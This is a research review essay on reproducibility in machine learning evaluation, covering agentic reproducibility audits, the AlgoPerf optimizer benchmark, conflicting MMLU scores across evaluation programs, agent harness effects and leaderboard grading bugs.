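Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, went further and compared authors' statements with their code. For each of the 133 experimental tables and figures in the 36 papers accepted at STAI-X 2026, authors stated which script produced it, what data the script needed, how long it should take to run and how closely a new run should match. An AI agent then inspected the code and ran what it could, for up to 30 minutes per result. Human reviewers approved each complaint before the authors saw it.

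The reviewers raised 20 issues with ten papers. Fourteen involved missing code, nine of them in a single paper. Its authors acknowledged that several scripts they had declared available were missing. The organisers would not publish a paper until its authors had dealt with the issues, and all ten teams updated their code.

The reviewers eventually closed all 20 issues, but this doesn't mean they reproduced all the results. For six issues, the agent had only confirmed that the authors had supplied the missing code. Across the conference, limits on time or computing power prevented full reproduction of 68 of the 133 results.

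To test the value of the authors' statements, Dong and colleagues repeated the audit on the ten papers three times with completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agent decided that authors needed to act in 68 of 117 cases with completed checklists and 84 of 117 with blank ones. Some of the difference probably reflects useful information, because authors can explain that private data prevent a full run. But nobody established the correct decision for each case, so the lower number isn't necessarily more accurate.

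The statements also sometimes led the agent away from a problem. One team had written that a table came from saved results. In all three audits where the agent had this statement, it rebuilt the table from those results and looked no further. In one audit without the statement, the agent read the code that had generated the data and found a threshold that differed from the paper's.

### Better reporting and more reliable comparisons

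These studies show that conferences can get authors to release more code and repair some of it. None measured whether the reported gains became more accurate. The STAI-X audit checked whether code produced the published numbers, which it can do even when a baseline is badly tuned. Pineau and colleagues cite evidence from medicine that a checklist for clinical trials made reports more complete, but that evidence also concerns reporting rather than accuracy. In graph learning, most papers now give standard deviations, but outdated baselines remain common.

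Researchers could test the effect of reporting rules directly by randomly assigning authors to either a standard or a stricter checklist. They could then re-run the baselines from both groups' papers with equal care and compare how much the reported gains shrink.

### Costs, private data and unreleased models

Running extra seeds can take a lot of compute, and NeurIPS accepts this as a reason for leaving out error bars. But most of the six kinds of information already exist when a project ends. If a team tests five methods with ten seeds each on 10,000 items, it has 500,000 right-or-wrong results, which fit into half a megabyte at one character each. Saving too little can also lead to more computation later. Eimer and colleagues describe an imaginary team that keeps only its final scores, later needs to know how much memory its method used, and has to run experiments for another 2,000 processor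 hours.

Some authors instead promise to share their materials on request. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had made this promise. The authors did not provide the data for 93% of these papers. Conferences and journals therefore have good reason to require the materials at publication.

Authors who can't release their data for legal or privacy reasons still have several options:

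- If the data are available under licence, they can publish record numbers and the code that selects and prepares the records. Anyone else with a licence can then rebuild the same sample.
- They can release artificial data with similar statistical properties. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a study of racial bias in a healthcare algorithm. Other researchers can use such data to run the code and look for mistakes, but not to confirm the published scores.
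- They can repeat the main comparison on a public dataset, as Pineau and colleagues suggest.
- They can publish predictions and correct labels under random identifiers, if this would not expose anyone. Readers could then recalculate the metrics and make paired comparisons.

Companies sometimes keep their models private. NeurIPS strongly encourages authors to submit code but does not require it. For closed models, its checklist allows other ways of verifying results, such as access through a hosted service. But the company can change a hosted model without notice, so a later test may not measure the same system.

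Stored outputs don't have this problem, because other researchers can score them again with a different program, as Lyu did. If the test questions are secret, publishing full outputs could leak the questions into later models' training data. Listing only the numbers of the questions each model got right would be much less risky and would still allow a paired comparison.

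## Shared benchmarks and independent re-runs

Better reporting makes a comparison easier to judge, but the new method's authors still run it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) calls this a conflict of interest, because the main evidence for a technique usually comes from the paper that introduces it.

So that authors don't control the comparison of their own methods, organisers can fix the data, code, tuning rules and scoring in advance and invite entries, as ShrinkBench partly does for pruning. Alternatively, other people can re-run the methods after publication. Dahl and colleagues prefer the first approach, because supporters of a losing method can always find fault with the set-up of a later study. The dispute over how to rank Mars and Muon is an example.

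### How AlgoPerf fixes the conditions

Dahl and colleagues designed the AlgoPerf benchmark to compare training algorithms. Each task, or workload, has a fixed dataset, network, loss function and target score on validation data. The first competition had eight workloads, including image classification, speech recognition, translation and the reconstruction of MRI scans. A submission's result on a workload is the time it takes to reach the target on a machine with eight V100 GPUs. If it doesn't reach the target within the time limit, its time counts as infinite.

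Entrants write the rule for updating the weights and may choose how to select and order the training examples. They cannot change the network, and the batch size is the only setting they may choose separately for each workload.

Tuning follows one of two sets of rules. Under external tuning, entrants submit a search space that applies to every workload. The organisers draw five configurations from it, run each and keep the fastest time to the target. They repeat this with five seeds and take the median. Under self-tuning, the algorithm gets no outside search, and any time it spends trying out settings counts as training time. Both sets of rules therefore penalise an algorithm with many sensitive settings.

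The overall score depends on how close each submission comes to the fastest one. Let ρ(τ) be the share of workloads on which a submission reaches the target within τ times the fastest submission's time. Then

score = (area under ρ(τ) between τ = 1 and τ = τ_max) / (τ_max − 1)

Suppose there are two workloads and τ_max is 4. A submission that is fastest on one and takes twice the fastest time on the other has ρ = 0.5 up to τ = 2 and ρ = 1 after that. The area is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so the score is 2.5/3, or 0.83. If it misses the target on the second workload, the score falls to 0.5. A new, faster entry lowers everyone else's score, so scores from different rounds are not comparable.

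### The first competition

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of MLCommons' AlgoPerf competition, which drew 18 submissions from 10 teams. Distributed Shampoo, which works on whole matrices as Muon does, won under external tuning. It trained about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a close relative of AdamW. Under self-tuning, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, by about 8%.

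Distributed Shampoo was the fastest on only two of the eight workloads and won mainly because it was reliable. Its average speed was only 2% better than the runner-up's. These averages count a missed target as reached exactly at the time limit, which makes submissions that fail look faster than they are. One submission came third in average speed although it had valid times on only four workloads.

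The ranking did not depend much on the choice of workloads. When the organisers left out one workload at a time, the winners changed in only one case. Chance had more effect when a submission's performance was close to a target. Only one submission reliably reached the image classification target for ResNet-50, but three others reached it in at least one of their five repetitions. The organisers used the median so that a single lucky run would not count.

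Making the timing fair took a lot of engineering. Entrants could use either JAX or PyTorch, and the same workload could differ in speed by up to 60% between the two frameworks. The organisers reduced most of these gaps to 12% or less. They also had to match defaults that users rarely notice, such as how each framework sets a layer's starting weights.

Comparing methods this carefully takes a lot of compute. One externally tuned submission must be run on eight workloads and six modified versions that test robustness, with five configurations and five repetitions for each, which makes 14 × 5 × 5 = 350 runs. A submission's runs took about 3,469 hours on average, or nearly 28,000 GPU-hours. The whole competition used about 49,240 machine-hours.

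### How the rules affect the ranking

A later round used four newer A100 GPUs and added a language model as a ninth workload. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the round's self-tuning results for 13 submissions. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW won again, although it reached the target on only six of the nine workloads.

The runner-up was in effect ordinary AdamW. It was submitted as AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW, but it phased that average in over 500,000 steps. The workloads last roughly 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the average hardly took effect. A submission that did use the average came twelfth. If the runner-up had appeared in an ordinary paper, readers could easily have credited its gain to the added average.

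The organisers also recalculated the scores with every target made 10% easier.

| Submission | Score (rank), original targets | Score (rank), easier targets |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2, PyTorch | 0.568 (1) | 0.607 (3) |
| AdEMAMix, in effect AdamW | 0.519 (2) | 0.521 (7) |
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2, JAX | 0.441 (5) | 0.685 (1) |
| Muon, PyTorch | 0.423 (6) | 0.599 (4) |
| AdEMAMix, working as intended | 0.246 (12) | 0.625 (2) |

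When the targets were made 10% easier, AdEMAMix rose from twelfth to second because it had narrowly missed several of the original ones. The easier targets are not necessarily fairer, since the same 10% change makes some workloads far easier than others. The baseline reached the easier target in about 5% of the original time on ad-click prediction, compared with about 75% on the language model. A ranking this sensitive to the targets is weak evidence that one algorithm is generally better than another.

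The tuning rules matter as much. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues tried 100 configurations of several optimizers and divided each workload's time limit by the time needed to reach the target, so higher is better. When they chose the best configuration for each workload separately, Muon averaged 1.97 and NAdamW, the baseline's optimizer, averaged 1.51. With a single configuration for all nine workloads, Muon averaged 0.93 and NAdamW 0.99. Some of these times are extrapolations, and choosing the best of 100 runs favours lucky ones, but the reversal fits the earlier finding that limited tuning hurts Muon more. A self-tuning contest shows which optimizer to use without a search, and someone who can run a search may need a different one.

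Even under fixed rules, a benchmark score depends on an algorithm's implementation as well as the algorithm itself. Two versions of Muon scored 0.285 and 0.423, and the organisers changed one factor at a time to test what caused the difference.

| Muon version | Score |
|---|---|
| JAX | 0.285 |
| PyTorch, same settings | 0.297 |
| Also dividing the matrix work among the GPUs | 0.314 |
| Also using better hyperparameters | 0.423 |

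Most of the gain came from the hyperparameters. Dividing the work added 0.017 points with the old settings and 0.040 with the new ones, so the two changes interact.

### Three MMLU scores for one language model

For language models, the usual shared tool is a program that sends benchmark questions to any model and scores the answers. Widely used examples are EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness and Stanford's HELM. But two such programs can give the same model very different scores on the same questions.

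In 2023, users of a public leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. The benchmark was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to three ways of deciding which answer a model had chosen:

- The benchmark's original code compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and ignores everything else the model might write.
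- HELM takes the token the model actually produces, so the answer is wrong if that token is not the correct letter.
- The Harness, in its version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each with its letter and its text.

The prompts also differed slightly. The company, which ran the leaderboard, then scored several models with all three programs.

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
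|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by 7.8 points with the original code and trails it by 3.9 points with the Harness. Applying the same correction to every score would not fix this, because the two stronger models scored lower with the Harness and the weakest scored higher. EleutherAI's community then updated the Harness to match the original code, and the leaderboard had to rerun all its models. Readers therefore need to know the program's version as well as its name to identify the conditions behind a score.

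Different programs don't always disagree this much. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists several programs that run GPQA-Diamond, the science test, with different prompts and temperatures, but it finds that developers' published scores match those from independent runs.

### One setting for every model

Testing every model with the same program and settings removes most of the difference due to scoring, but the settings may suit some models better than others. *dQwen3.5* (2026) tests diffusion language models, which fill in and revise many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. It uses the same text-generation procedure for all of them. Over 18 comparisons, the median difference from the developers' own scores is about two points. But Dream-7B's score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, falls from 57.9% to 44.5%, and its lead over LLaDA-8B shrinks from 22.5 points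 to 11.0.

The developers' scores reflect settings chosen to suit each model, and the common procedure may understate what Dream-7B can do, so neither lead is definitive.

The same problem is larger for agents, which need surrounding software to give them tools and decide when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, with a standard agent program and 55.4% with Anthropic's program, Claude Code. A paper that compared its new agent with the lower score could report a gain of 9.5 points without using a better model.

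Hayler and colleagues deal with this in RelArena by accepting two kinds of entry. A "model" entry supplies a search space, and RelArena tunes the model in a standard way. A "system" entry may use any tuning procedure. Comparing model entries isolates the effect of the method, while comparing system entries shows which complete package works best.

### Shared tests wear out

A widely used benchmark also gives developers a reason to fit their models to it. Hugging Face replaced its leaderboard's tests after about a year because, according to its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, models had reached human-level scores on some of them and newer models showed signs of having trained on the questions. Harder tests solve these problems for a while, but a new model's score on them cannot be compared with an older model's score on the previous set.

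*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) shows how much deliberate cheating can raise scores. Small models overfitted to public test sets scored 94% to 96% on NarrativeQA, a reading test, while GPT-4o, the best model on HELM's leaderboard, had scored 80.4%. The experiment shows only what is possible, and the earlier study of 47 public models found that ordinary contamination rarely changed their ranking. Keeping the questions secret reduces the risk, but then outsiders cannot check them for mistakes.

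### One mistake in everybody's scores

A mistake in shared code also affects everyone who uses it, as the DeepSpeed bug did in training. It may do little harm to a comparison if it affects every method equally. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) re-examined the public records of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many agents through common software, and found a mistake that affected them unequally.

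The benchmark asks agents to change flight reservations for simulated customers. HAL had tested nine models with two agent programs, one written for this benchmark and one for general use. On 41 of the 50 tasks, the general program scored 13 points lower. But the scoring code ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general program often closed conversations in a way that did not count as an ending. As a result, only 51% of its attempts were graded, compared with 98% for the specialised program. Ungraded attempts were recorded as failures.

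When Liu graded the missing attempts, the general program's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the overall gap disappeared. Much of the increase came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. The general program still trailed for seven of the nine models. The correction therefore removes the evidence for a large gap, but it doesn't prove that the programs are equally good.

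HAL's maintainers confirmed this error and two others within five weeks. They added warnings to the leaderboard but had not changed the scores by early November 2026. Liu found the errors using only the published records, without running any models. When every team has private evaluation code, there may be just as many mistakes, but nobody outside the team can find them.

An unusual score can reveal an error. Hayler and colleagues noticed that a standard baseline in the second version of RelBench scored 50% on a measure where guessing also scores 50%. The code had given the baseline only missing values at test time. Other errors can't be detected from the score. *Rollout Cards* (2026) reports that two common evaluation programs cut off the start of a prompt that is too long for the model and then record the result as complete.

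### Papers with Code and its successors

An easier approach is to collect the scores that papers have already published. Papers with Code, a website launched in 2018, linked papers to their code and arranged reported scores into leaderboards. Coursera cites a count of more than 1,500 leaderboards. The site joined Facebook's AI division in 2019 and shut down in July 2025.

Accounts differ on how much survived. Coursera says the data remain public. In *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026) say the loss is not fully recoverable, and mention old results tables and links to independent implementations that volunteers had added. Both accounts can be true if the public copy is incomplete.

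Hugging Face promised to continue the work, but it accepts results only for models that are public on its site and run with supported tests. This makes the scores easier to check but leaves out many papers. In 2026 a Hugging Face employee began a separate revival. In *Reviving Papers with Code*, nielz_r describes using AI agents to extract scores from papers and personally checking the results.

Even a complete collection of results cannot remove differences that already existed between the papers. A leaderboard could list both of LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores, 63.7% and 48.8%, without a copying mistake. Ritzert acknowledges that the graph-learning leaderboard may combine results from incompatible test procedures.

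*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) tries to preserve the conditions of each evaluation along with its score. Its database covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, and keeps conflicting scores as separate records with whatever is known about each. Records often lack details, which a common format can make visible but cannot supply. Averaged over 31 sources and formats, only 23% of records state the sampling temperature and only 23% state the limit on output length.

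The metric's name can also be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. It is exp(L/N), where L is the total prediction loss and N is the number of either tokens or words. Llama-2-7B's perplexity on one standard text is 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. A team that compared a compressed model's perplexity per token with the original's perplexity per word could wrongly conclude that compression had improved the model.

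Batzner and colleagues also re-ran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results question by question with HELM's official records. On one benchmark, the same recipe had selected different examples because other software had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official records for one family of models contained only empty answers, which scored zero, but the new run produced real answers. Without records for each question, both problems would have looked like ordinary differences in scores.

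Such differences may affect rankings less than scores, but the evidence is limited. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) rebuilt 14 HELM benchmarks and reports that its rankings had an average correlation with HELM's of 0.74 on the ten benchmarks it kept and 0.25 on the four it excluded. Only three models appear in both sets of results, so swapping two adjacent models in one ranking can lower the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

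### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

Independent re-runs avoid the problem by producing new scores. The best-known effort began as a challenge at ICLR in 2018, ran again at ICLR and NeurIPS in 2019, and then continued every year as the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. In 2026 it became an official track at NeurIPS, which presents the accepted reports alongside other papers. A careful re-run can now count as a conference publication, which gives researchers a better reason to do one.

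Volunteers choose the individual papers that the Challenge reports on, so its results do not give a failure rate for the whole field. A re-run also tests a gain only if it includes strong baselines. López-Moreno and colleagues cite a study in which only seven of 18 algorithms from leading conferences were reproducible, and simple methods could beat six of those seven.

Some contests now require entries to be re-run. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* says the company reproduced every record-breaking entry in a machine-learning contest before accepting it. Some of the strongest entries came from careful tuning of existing components. A contest can reward such tuning openly, so nobody has to present it as a new method.

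Missing code and trained weights limit both shared benchmarks and independent re-runs. *Position* (2026), a paper on making results easier to verify, finds public code for around half of the conference papers it examined, and many of these releases lack the trained weights. It also cites another count, in which only 20% of papers at three conferences in 2024 had public code.

### Can AI agents make re-runs routine?

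AI agents can do much of the work of installing old software, finding the right script and comparing its output with a paper. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce published results from the papers' code. In the HAL results that Batzner and colleagues analysed, success depended on the combination of model and agent program. With both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code cost less than CORE-Agent, a program written for the benchmark, but it was more accurate with one model and less accurate with the other.

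The cost comparison needs rechecking because Liu later found that HAL had counted some model calls twice. The recorded cost was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. Whether a run was affected depended partly on the agent program, and this comparison is between agent programs.

Agents also make mistakes that a success rate can hide. In the STAI-X audit, an author's statement led the agent away from a discrepancy in the code. The audit also could not fully reproduce about half of the results because time and computing power were limited.

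Those limits would remain even with an agent that never made a coding mistake, because a controlled comparison needs the original data and enough computing power to train and tune every method. An agent could write an AlgoPerf submission in an afternoon, but scoring it under the first competition's external tuning rules would still take nearly 28,000 GPU-hours. When the training code has not been released, the agent also has to rebuild it from the paper's description, as Hayler and colleagues did for one method. A poor reconstruction produces another weak baseline.

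Agents are therefore most useful for re-runs that need little compute. They can re-score stored outputs, test public models under the same settings, or repeat small training experiments with more seeds and better-tuned baselines. Large training comparisons remain occasional projects for groups with a lot of hardware.

Outsiders can send closed models the same questions under the same settings, which controls for differences in scoring, although some companies do not reveal the token probabilities that the original MMLU code needs. But outsiders cannot retrain these models on other data or with another method, so if a company credits a new training technique for its model's higher score, only the company can run the experiment that would test the claim.
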